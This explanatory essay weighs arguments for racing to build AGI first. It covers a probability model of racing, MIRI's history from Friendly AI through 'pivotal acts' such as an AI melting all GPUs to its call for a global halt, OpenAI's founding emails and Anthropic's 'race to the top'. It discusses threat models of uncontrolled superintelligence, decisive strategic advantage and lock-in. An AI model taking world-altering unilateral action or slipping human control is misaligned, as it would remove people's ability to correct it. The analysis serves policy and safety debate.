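# Should anyone race to build AGI first in order to secure a Friendly AI future?

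## What the argument for being first claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best humans across all cognitive work. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are working towards it, and officials in Washington speak of a race with China to build it. Some of the people most worried about a badly built or badly used AGI have concluded that they, or somebody they trust, should build it before anyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, once planned to finish a safe system before others finished an unsafe one. Company heads and politicians now make related arguments that careful firms or democratic states should be first.

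### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in strictness. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and to pursue complex goals by itself over long periods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires this level of skill only in most cognitive tasks. AGI arrives sooner under a looser definition, and a few writers say it is already here.

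Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. It could follow AGI quickly if AI systems took over improving AI, with each generation building a better one in less time than the last. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and they disagree about whether it would happen. If it did, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability.

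Friendly AI is the older name, from Yudkowsky's circle, for a very powerful AI whose goals make the future go well for humanity. Alignment, the more common word today, means something narrower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a system aligned, roughly, when it acts as its users or designers intend, so an AGI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned but not Friendly. Some developers still aim for more than obedience. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they hope to give the models good values of their own. For now, though, they ask the models to put human oversight ahead of their own ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and could leave a model with bad values that people need to correct.

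A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how AGI might provide such a lead. AGI could do most human labour, and many AGI systems working together could speed up research, production and decision-making. A country that gained a massive economic and technological lead this way could then turn it into a military one.

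Lock-in is a state in which some values or rulers become very hard to ever displace. The usual fear is that an authoritarian government would use a decisive strategic advantage to abolish free elections and make its control of the population permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that reckless developers might also lock in the wrong values, even if they escaped every other catastrophe, and leave the world permanently worse than it could have been. The prospect of lock-in therefore makes being first look valuable, but it also makes a hasty winner's mistakes more serious.

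### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI is coming, whether or not we build it.
2. Whoever first controls it will shape the long-run future.
3. We would shape that future better than our rivals would.
4. Trying to be first raises our chance of being first by enough to outweigh the danger that trying adds.
5. So we should race.

"We" can mean a small group of researchers, a company or a country, and how believable the premises are depends on which one is meant. A person might trust a particular laboratory but not the government that could take it over.

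Much expert opinion supports the claim that AGI is coming. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have moved earlier since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had become better at building its own successors. This evidence helps predict when AGI will arrive if developers carry on. It is much less useful for judging the claim that AGI will come "whether or not we build it", which depends on what would happen if one careful developer, or one country, held back. Askell and colleagues are open about this gap. They describe Anthropic's strategy as a "calculated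 bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

The next step in the argument is that the first to control AGI shapes the future. President Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, has made a similar claim, proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a developer could build the first superintelligence and fail to control it, in which case no human group would shape the future. The developer would also have to keep control, and its lead might not last.

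Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate two versions of the argument for being first that people tend to conflate in public debate. In the self-interested version, a state should race because a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would threaten its security and prosperity. In the moral version, the state should race because its victory would be much better for the world as a whole. The moral version is harder to defend, since nearly every state would prefer its own victory and they cannot all be right that the world would benefit. Anyone who wants to be first in order to secure a Friendly AI future, whether for a state or a company, is making the moral version of the argument.

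Amodei has made a case of this kind for democracies. In his "entente" strategy, quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, a coalition of democratic states gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. *The Hopium Wars* argues that this strategy fails whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, because in an AGI race between the United States and China "the only winners will be machines". A critic can therefore grant that our values are better than the Chinese government's and still reject the strategy.

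Popular versions of the argument often skip the trade-off between winning and safety. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the common version, in which an authoritarian government could end up building the most powerful technology in history if the United States slows down and China does not. It quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, who put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Even if he was right about the lead, his remark covers only the chance of staying ahead, and saving a month by cutting short a safety test also reduces safety.

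More careful supporters of racing do address safety, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report their reasoning fairly. Alignment research may require advanced systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, in which case slowing AI would also slow alignment research. And if an aligned AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, it would be better, other things equal, to have it early.

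### What counts as racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI when its conduct in frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) comes mainly from the goal of speeding up its own work to reach AGI before others. Such an actor will avoid rules and promises that would slow it down, and will try to slow its competitors. On their definition, a rivalry over AI is a race only if it has a finish, which a decisive strategic advantage would provide. Countries compete over economic growth, for example, but they are not in a "GDP race" because none of them can win for good. If AI gives nobody the power to dominate the rest, the countries that come second may catch up in time, and losing is much less frightening.

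It follows that a company can try to build AGI and work at the frontier without racing. A company is racing when its decisions are driven mainly by the wish to get there before others, at some cost to safety. Anthropic's leadership claims that the company is not racing in this sense. The company calls its strategy a "race to the top", meaning competition in which rivals copy a leading company's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He now favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without a full stop. Yet he also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore accepts something close to the first three premises but does not draw the conclusion without qualification.

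He also concedes that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' safety standards, but that being ahead accelerates the field. This is a problem for any definition of racing that depends on motive, because outsiders cannot see motives and a company that does not want to race may still make its rivals hurry. Effects matter more than intentions when judging whether a policy is wise, and a simple comparison of probabilities can be used to weigh those effects against each other.

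### The comparison as a formula

Let p be our chance of being first if we race, and q our chance if we do not. Let s be the chance of a good outcome if we race and win, and s′ the chance if we win without racing. Let t be the chance of a good outcome if a rival wins while we race, and t′ the chance if a rival wins while we do not. Racing is the better choice when

p·s + (1−p)·t > q·s′ + (1−q)·t′

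The left side is the chance of a good outcome if we race, counting both the futures in which we win and those in which a rival does. The right side is the same chance if we don't race. Two examples with invented numbers show how different values can reverse the answer.

| | Milder rival | Dangerous rival |
|---|---|---|
| Our chance of being first: racing (p), not racing (q) | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 |
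| Good outcome if we win: racing (s), not racing (s′) | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Good outcome if a rival wins: we race (t), we do not (t′) | 0.3, 0.45 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Total if we race | 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42 | 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 |
| Total if we do not race | 0.21 + 0.315 = 0.525 | 0.21 + 0.07 = 0.28 |

Against the milder rival, racing doubles our chance of being first but lowers the chance of a good outcome from 0.525 to 0.42. Against the dangerous rival, racing raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.28 to 0.34. Our chance of being first and our own safety are the same in both columns. The results differ because the second rival is much more dangerous, and our racing doesn't make it worse.

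With these numbers it takes both changes to reverse the result. Keep the milder rival but assume that our racing has no effect on it (t and t′ both 0.45), and racing loses by 0.48 to 0.525. Make the rival more dangerous but let our racing still do the same damage as before (t = 0.1, t′ = 0.25), and racing loses again, by 0.34 to 0.385. The reason is easier to see when the inequality is rearranged:

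(p−q)·(s′−t′) > p·(s′−s) + (1−p)·(t′−t)

The left side is the benefit of racing, which is the extra chance of being first, p−q, multiplied by how much better our victory would be than the rival's. The right side contains two losses, the safety we give up in our own system and the safety the rival's system loses because we race. People who argue for racing talk mostly about the left side. Even if our victory would be much better than the rival's, that difference is multiplied by p−q, which is only 0.3 here and might be far smaller for a company that is one of several near the front.

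The inequality above also shows when fear of disaster won't restrain anyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a winner-takes-all race, already under way, in which a catastrophe would strike both the winner and the loser. The harm enters both players' payoffs equally and cancels out when each decides whether to go first, so a bigger catastrophe does not make either of them wait. Similarly, if our racing changes neither our own safety nor the rival's, both safety losses in the inequality are zero, and any advantage of our victory over theirs is enough to justify racing. If the chance of a good outcome is 2 per cent if we win and 1 per cent if they do, we should race, although ruin is nearly certain either way. This result depends on the assumption that racing adds no danger, which many people who write about AI races reject.

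"Good outcome" is a coarse measure because the formula counts a rival's tyranny and human extinction as equal failures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges a similar simplification in its model of states racing for AI.

The 2025 paper notes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, and that allowing for this could make racing somewhat more tempting, particularly where the risk of catastrophe is low. It suggests accounting for this preference by treating the probabilities as expected values. Suppose a rival's victory brings a 60 per cent chance of a world half as good as the best one, and otherwise ruin. Then t is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

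In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states and value three outcomes separately. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth less the more the winner gains over the loser, and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the value of any victory. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers that they warn are very uncertain. If the harm from a catastrophe is great enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. This result differs from Tan's largely because a state's own choice can change the danger.

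The numbers in the formula are hard to estimate, even the simplest one, the chance of being first. "Not racing" could mean a halt, a short delay or a negotiated slowdown, and q, s′ and t′ differ for each. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead before Chinese projects pull ahead. If he is right, q stays close to p for a short delay and falls sharply for a long one. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

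Most of the dispute is about which values to use in this sum. People disagree about what makes an outcome good, and whether caring about the future for its own sake favours haste. They also disagree about whether the first to build AGI would keep control of events, how much racing would reduce safety, and whether any developer deserves the trust that a high s implies. Finally, they disagree about whether rivals would race whatever we did, or would slow down if everyone else did.

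## The original case: finish a Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one

The idea of finishing a safe AI before something worse happens grew out of a fear of nanotechnology. In the 1990s some transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and other human limits with technology, worried about "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating nanobots that would kill everyone. In 1999 Yudkowsky told a transhumanist mailing list that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, and perhaps as early as 2003. He thought 2020 was a realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond the human level, but hoped his own project might get there by 2006. Because he thought every year of delay gave humanity another chance to wipe itself out, he wrote that he was not "picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". By the Singularity he meant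 the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that would follow.

A year later he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute predicted on its website that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Nick Bostrom made a more sober version of the argument in 2002. He wrote that it would be better for superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because superintelligence would help people develop defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

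Neither the war nor the AI arrived when expected. The plan also rested on a deeper mistake, the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI has since given this assumption as its reason for first trying to speed up AI, in a passage that appears in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). If the assumption were true, it would hardly matter who built the AI or how carefully, and the priority would be to build it quickly.

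### Why Yudkowsky stopped racing

Yudkowsky soon began to work on making an AI benevolent. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. But he later admitted that he had still not really believed he could fail. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how this changed in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, as far as they were coherent at all, they would have led to disaster. He had never written the code, but he took no comfort from that, because he had fully intended to.

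He had previously argued for going ahead at full speed, acknowledging the risk of a fundamental mistake but judging it worth taking. He now saw that a good argument for taking a risk doesn't reduce it. He also saw that he was "not being graded on a curve". Even the most careful project in the world can fall short of what the problem requires, and then everyone dies, just as if a careless project had won. He decided that, given how little he knew, the only policy that could have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe.

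Other AGI researchers told him that if he delayed in order to work on safety, projects with no interest in Friendly AI would beat him. He had once said the same, but he now suspected that people said it because losing to a rival felt real to them and killing six billion people did not. He acknowledged that this was a guess about psychology. It doesn't refute the argument, because a rival can be dangerous even if people fear it for bad reasons. One commenter on the post granted that it can be right to cut some precautions to beat a more reckless project, if the extra chance of winning outweighs the extra danger, but worried that people would be biased in weighing the two.

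### Solve Friendliness, then build

Yudkowsky no longer wanted to rush, but he still aimed to build the AI himself. In a video online by 2011, he explained that his job was to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then build it. "Someone has to do it," he said. "'Someone' is us." A commenter quotes the video in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

The case for this plan begins with the claim that nobody can stop every AI project forever, because building a superintelligence might take good ideas more than rare materials, and computers keep getting cheaper. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see somebody enhance human intelligence instead, and he offered his ideas to anyone who could find at least $100 million a year for it. But he wrote that humanity was not attentive enough to support such projects, while "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

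The next claim is that a superintelligence will be deadly unless its builders have solved Friendliness. Human values are complicated, and most goals an AI could have are incompatible with human survival. People will not be able to defend themselves against a superintelligence with the wrong goals, but a Friendly one could prevent it from arising, so somebody must build the Friendly one first. Hardly anyone else took the problem seriously, so the Institute took on the job.

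Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought about it longer and were free of the faults they wish they did not have. It would then act on whatever these wishes had in common, rather than simply obey the Institute's staff. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". The idea partly answers the worry that the first to build AGI would impose their own values on everyone else, although the AI's programmers would still decide how it worked out what people would want.

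By Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, the Institute was no longer racing, because although it wanted to be first, it refused to let its rivals determine how fast it worked. In a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that by far the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it. He told readers of his 2008 post that they would not see what the problem required of them until they had completely stopped thinking about their rivals.

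### Whether a careful project could come first

Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected to this in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it beforehand would probably not be first. He also thought people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things.

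Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there was no point in moving faster unless the plan led to a good outcome. If researchers intend to launch an AGI only when they know it is Friendly, skipping the work on Friendliness won't let them launch sooner. He agreed that thinking about AGI designs might teach researchers something about Friendliness, provided they did it to learn and not to build. Yudkowsky added that Friendly AI research was AGI research with the unsafe designs ruled out, and that Friendliness was not a module someone could attach to a finished AGI.

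Legg answered that this did not change his point. The Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought AGI safety was a crazy idea, so it would not be hard to do better than they would. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence, he preferred "a machine that will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He therefore wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whether or not anyone could prove it was safe.

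An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a hurried project that does some safety work has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, while a careful project that solves Friendliness before building has a 2 per cent chance. Suppose also that the careful project's AI would turn out well 90 per cent of the time, and a careless rival's AI never would. The careful project then gives humanity a 1.8 per cent chance of a good future. The hurried project gives a better chance only if its own AI is more than 3.6 per cent likely to turn out well.

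Legg's argument requires that partial safety work can help a hurried project meet a standard like this one. Nesov believed it could not, and compared the problem to guessing a 150-bit secret key. Someone who has found 100 bits and finds 10 more at the last minute still has 40 to go, which leaves about a trillion possible keys. The extra work makes success a thousand times more likely, but still practically impossible. Being somewhat more careful than your rivals is no use if aligning an AI resembles finding a key, but Legg has the better argument if it resembles most engineering, where partial knowledge usually gives partial safety.

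Nesov wrote that a plan known to have a 1 per cent chance of working would count as a design for Friendly AI, and that people should use it if the alternative was near-certain doom. But he denied that feeling hopeful about a design amounted to knowing it had such a chance.

Another commenter thought there might be a range of outcomes, some better for people than others, rather than a simple pass or fail. The commenter warned that a developer who believed in pass or fail might gamble on a pass when it could have settled for something in between. They cited a 2008 survey that put the risk of outright failure before 2100 at about 5 per cent.

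Yudkowsky had a further reason for thinking that a careful project might win. A commenter called Yvain had suggested that the Institute should do Friendliness research only until the last moment when it could still beat its competitors, and said Yudkowsky must think very little of those competitors if he planned to take longer. Yudkowsky replied that in 2000 he had been about as clever and well informed as anyone could be while still being foolish enough to charge ahead. He argued that anyone who learned much more than he had known then would see the danger and slow down, and that those who did not see it would waste their time on vague and sloppy methods. He admitted that he was generalising from one case, and called this hope the last thread on which humanity's fate hung.

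A later reader pointed out two weaknesses in this argument. Intelligent people can have different values, and some, like oil company executives, will accept more risk to others than Yudkowsky would. A person who does care about the risk to others can also work for an institution that presses them to act on its values instead of their own.

Later events have supported this reader and, on the question of who would be first, Legg. Very capable people who knew the arguments about AI risk later founded or joined companies that build frontier AI, including Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The Institute never came close to building an AGI. However, Legg's success as a forecaster does not settle his dispute with Nesov over whether a hurried superintelligence would have any real chance of turning out well.

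### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", was once the Institute's director of research. He gave up the title some time after the Institute decided that OpenCog, his AGI project, no longer fitted its focus, but he remained an adviser. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he saw the main difference between his view and the Institute's as its belief in the Scary Idea, which he rejected. This is the idea that pursuing advanced AGI without a provably non-dangerous design is highly likely to end the human race.

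*Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes the reasons that Goertzel found for believing it:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- An AGI that began with roughly human values would probably drift quickly towards values with little or no respect for ours.
- An AGI that reached a certain level would be fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people would have little hope of stopping it.

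Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted these premises, but he did not accept them. He pointed out that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and he complained that people who demanded a provably safe AGI rarely explained what "provably" meant. He did agree that advanced AGI carried significant risks.

The first premise is the easiest to question, because developers choose a design and then test and correct it, rather than picking a mind at random. The Institute's supporters could answer that the range of designs that would go well is so narrow that developers will miss it unless they know exactly what they are aiming for. That answer again depends on whether partial knowledge gives partial safety.

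In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anybody would find a way to guarantee Friendliness. But they argued that people did not have to choose between holding back AGI and plunging in recklessly, since developers could look for ways to make an AGI significantly more likely than not to be Friendly. Nesov would have accepted odds like those, but he would have asked how they knew the odds were that good.

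If Goertzel is right, the Institute had less reason to delay its own AGI and less reason to fear that somebody else would finish first. The plan seemed urgent because the Institute expected almost any other group's AGI to kill everyone. If another group's AGI had an ordinary chance of going well, finishing first would matter less and would justify fewer sacrifices. However, Goertzel did propose an "AGI Nanny" to protect humanity while people developed dangerous technologies such as nanotechnology.

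### Whether the plan was bad even if alignment was easy

A tempting verdict on the plan is that it was worth trying, because nobody could have known how hard alignment would be. Wei Dai, who had argued against it since 2004, rejects this verdict in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He gives five reasons why people could have seen that it was a bad plan, even if alignment had turned out to be easy:

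1. The Institute was relying on its own new and controversial theory of what morality is.
2. A small team could not expect to find every hidden safety problem in time.
3. Success would have put world-altering power in the hands of a few people.
4. Most of the world would not have trusted them with it, had it known.
5. The plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and it made calls for a pause harder to hear.

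His second reason is the most damaging, because it implies that the Institute would have had no good option even after a successful project. Suppose the team had finished a design and found nothing wrong with it. A cautious team would have known it could have missed something and would not have launched the AI, which would have made the whole project pointless, while launching it anyway would have been reckless. In the comments, Dai compares this with cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system is secure and others have found years later that it was not, because the proofs had assumed something false. Those researchers had a simpler problem and a whole profession to check their work, and a small team working fast and in secret would have had neither.

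The plan's defenders had an answer to part of this. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, had argued years earlier that one purpose of a small Friendly AI team was to have a group that could abandon a design it could not show to be safe. MIRI did eventually stop, which is to its credit but also supports Dai's claim that a cautious team would never have launched anything.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher arguing partly as devil's advocate, made the best case for the plan. He had always understood it as a very bad plan that its supporters preferred because every other plan was worse, so critics could not refute it by listing its faults without comparing it with an alternative. If somebody was going to build a superintelligence anyway, he argued, a large international project would probably also rely on a doubtful theory of morality, miss hidden problems and leave a few people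 in a position to seize great power. He expected it to do no better than MIRI would have done in 2010, and probably much worse. He was also sceptical of Dai's fifth reason. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may well have brought people into AI, but he could have done all that without trying to build anything, and Byrnes doubted that anyone had founded DeepMind in order to beat MIRI.

Dai preferred instead to delay AI and first raise human intelligence, for instance by selecting embryos, so that smarter people could work on the problem later. Byrnes replied that today's geniuses have done more to advance unfriendly AI than Friendly AI, and that a world with more of them would probably reach the same disaster sooner. His point also counts against Yudkowsky's old hope that anyone clever enough to build AGI would be clever enough to slow down. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not strongly confident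 that Friendly AI, the Institute's chosen route, was easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might switch jobs if he found a better way.

Byrnes is right that we should compare the plan with the alternatives. But his comparison depends heavily on the claim that somebody will build superintelligence no matter what anyone does, and most of the plan's faults are tolerable only if that claim is true.

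### From a pivotal act to a halt

Around 2014 to 2016, MIRI's researchers turned to designing a limited AI that would carry out one task under human direction, because an AI that could safely run the whole future looked too hard to design. The task had to be a "pivotal act", an action large enough to end the immediate danger from other AI projects. One example was to melt all the GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. Another was to copy human minds onto fast computers, so that these people would have enough time to solve the full problem of Friendliness. A participant in the discussions at MIRI recalls suggesting that an AI might make billions of dollars instead, and being told that this was far too small.

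A limited AI is attractive because its builders do not need to give it a complete account of human values. But its operators would control an extremely powerful tool, which MIRI's researchers acknowledged would be a lasting temptation. The plan also assumed that AI would advance in a sudden leap, so that even a deliberately restricted system would be far ahead of every competitor. Dai doubts that a suitable task for such an AI exists. He argues that if an AI destroyed all the GPUs, people would start making new ones the next day and the race would begin again.

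People who were close to MIRI disagree about whether it still meant to do this itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Dai published his post, objects strongly to the claim that MIRI planned to take over the world. He sees a huge difference between planning a pivotal act and advising whoever builds such an AI, ideally someone with as much legitimacy as possible, to carry one out. The record is clearer for the early years, because Yudkowsky said in the 2011 video that the Institute existed to build a Friendly AI.

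MIRI eventually gave up on both versions. It reported in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its new priority. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, stated the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

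Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took this position to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online supplement, they answer "No" to the question of whether it is smarter to rush ahead so that the good guys have the lead. They argue that modern methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that learning to do better would normally take a great deal of trial and error, which a superintelligence would not allow. The operators of the Chernobyl reactor, they say, at least had safety manuals and a well-understood machine, while AI developers have neither. They conclude that the good intentions of whoever wins will make no difference, because an AI does not pick up its preferences from whoever happens to be nearest.

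Yudkowsky therefore still believes that the first superintelligence will decide humanity's future, and that it will kill everyone unless its builders know exactly what they are doing. He no longer believes that a careful group could learn enough in time. But this change alone does not rule out racing. If somebody is certain to build a superintelligence and racing adds no danger of its own, even a slightly better chance of success is reason enough to race. One commenter on Dai's post takes a similar view, writing that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to do it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided you have a way to align it.

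The argument against racing depends just as much on rejecting the other premise that Yudkowsky has dropped, that nobody can stop everyone from building AGI. He and Soares write that stopping is possible and "might not even be all that hard", because the main obstacle is that world leaders have not yet understood the danger. This is a claim about politics, and their expertise in AI does little to support it. Byrnes understands Yudkowsky to expect that stopping would delay superintelligence by a decade or two at most. MIRI's goal has changed less than its methods. Habryka describes the international ban it now seeks as another pivotal act, which governments would carry out instead of the AI that MIRI once planned to use.

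## The case for careful companies and democratic states staying in front

Yudkowsky no longer believes that somebody is bound to build AGI, but some of the people who run AI companies still do. Unlike MIRI, they argue that if nobody can stop AGI, careful people should help build it and stay ahead of those who are less careful. American officials and commentators make a similar argument about countries.

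### Someone other than Google

OpenAI began with this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future.

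*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a forum post, collects the emails, which became public through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman and OpenAI's blog. They are not a full record, because each side had reasons to release the ones that helped its case. But the founders were writing to each other rather than to the public, and they were frank about their rivals.

Google owned DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis had co-founded. In February 2016 Elon Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said he was worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". An email listed in The Tech Emails Files shows that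 at least one other person shared this worry.

Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". In an email that OpenAI has published, he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But the founders' main complaint about DeepMind was over who would control a working AGI, and starting another company does not settle that, because somebody would have to control its AGI too. By August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating with Musk over who would run OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, who reported their concerns to Musk, wrote that the one thing they would not give up seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

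The founders also wanted both to be first and to spread power widely, aims that are hard to reconcile. Brockman argued in 2016 that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Being first would then matter much less, because others would soon catch up. It would matter a great deal if the leader could pull away for good, but then the others could no longer restrain it. Sutskever saw part of the problem when a correspondent warned that publishing everything could be dangerous. He accepted that open research would help an unscrupulous developer with a lot of hardware if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI.

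OpenAI was a competitor from the start, although Brockman had hoped it would enter the field as a neutral group. On the day OpenAI was publicly announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to its staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI". He wanted the best AI results every year, about eight times as many GPUs, more than three times as many staff by 2020 and an overwhelming advantage in hardware, but he listed no safety research.

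In his first email, Altman had assumed that Google would make progress whatever he did. Yet in the same month as Altman's list, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to produce new results. DeepMind would surely have carried on without it, but OpenAI had given some help to the rival its founders most wanted to beat.

### How the race to the top is meant to work

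Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. According to Lawfare, he left because he feared that OpenAI did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, he recalled that the founders believed they "really needed to get it right", which was hard because developers grow AI models more than they build them.

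In his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. A careful company can therefore make its own AI safer. The race to the top is his account of how it can make everyone else's AI safer as well:

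1. The company develops a safety method or adopts a responsible practice.
2. It publishes the method, or becomes known for the practice.
3. Researchers, and sometimes customers and journalists, think better of the company because of it.
4. Rivals notice and copy it.
5. The company also publishes what it learns about the risks, which helps the public and governments to oversee the industry.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody is directing it.

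The mechanism is believable, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei names neither a practice that spread this way nor a company that changed, and he benefits if people believe the story. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, and that other companies may then overestimate how much it matters.

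Two examples from an earlier essay by Amodei, both quoted in Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, are easier to check. Other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. Some have also followed Anthropic in adding classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. However, Amodei reports that not every company has added them, that nothing requires companies to keep them, and that some might remove them to save money. Companies can be led by example to adopt a training method that also improves their product, but it may take a law to make them adopt a safeguard that only costs them money.

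Amodei insists that Anthropic's strategy does not depend on finishing a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one, since a rival that copies a good practice makes its own system safer even if it finishes first. But he also admits that leading makes the strategy work better and speeds up the field. Anthropic therefore has a safety reason to seek the lead, but seeking it may undo some of the good the company does. Amodei calls this a real tension. He says the company has made many mistakes in handling it, but has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

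Mowshowitz uses this admission against Amodei. He describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which pushes other companies to do both. Amodei did not concede that much, because he does not accept that Anthropic is racing. But a rival that feels it has to catch up will hurry either way. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but says the example is less powerful from there. That is plausible, but he does not estimate how much less, so we can't tell whether the extra influence is worth the extra speed.

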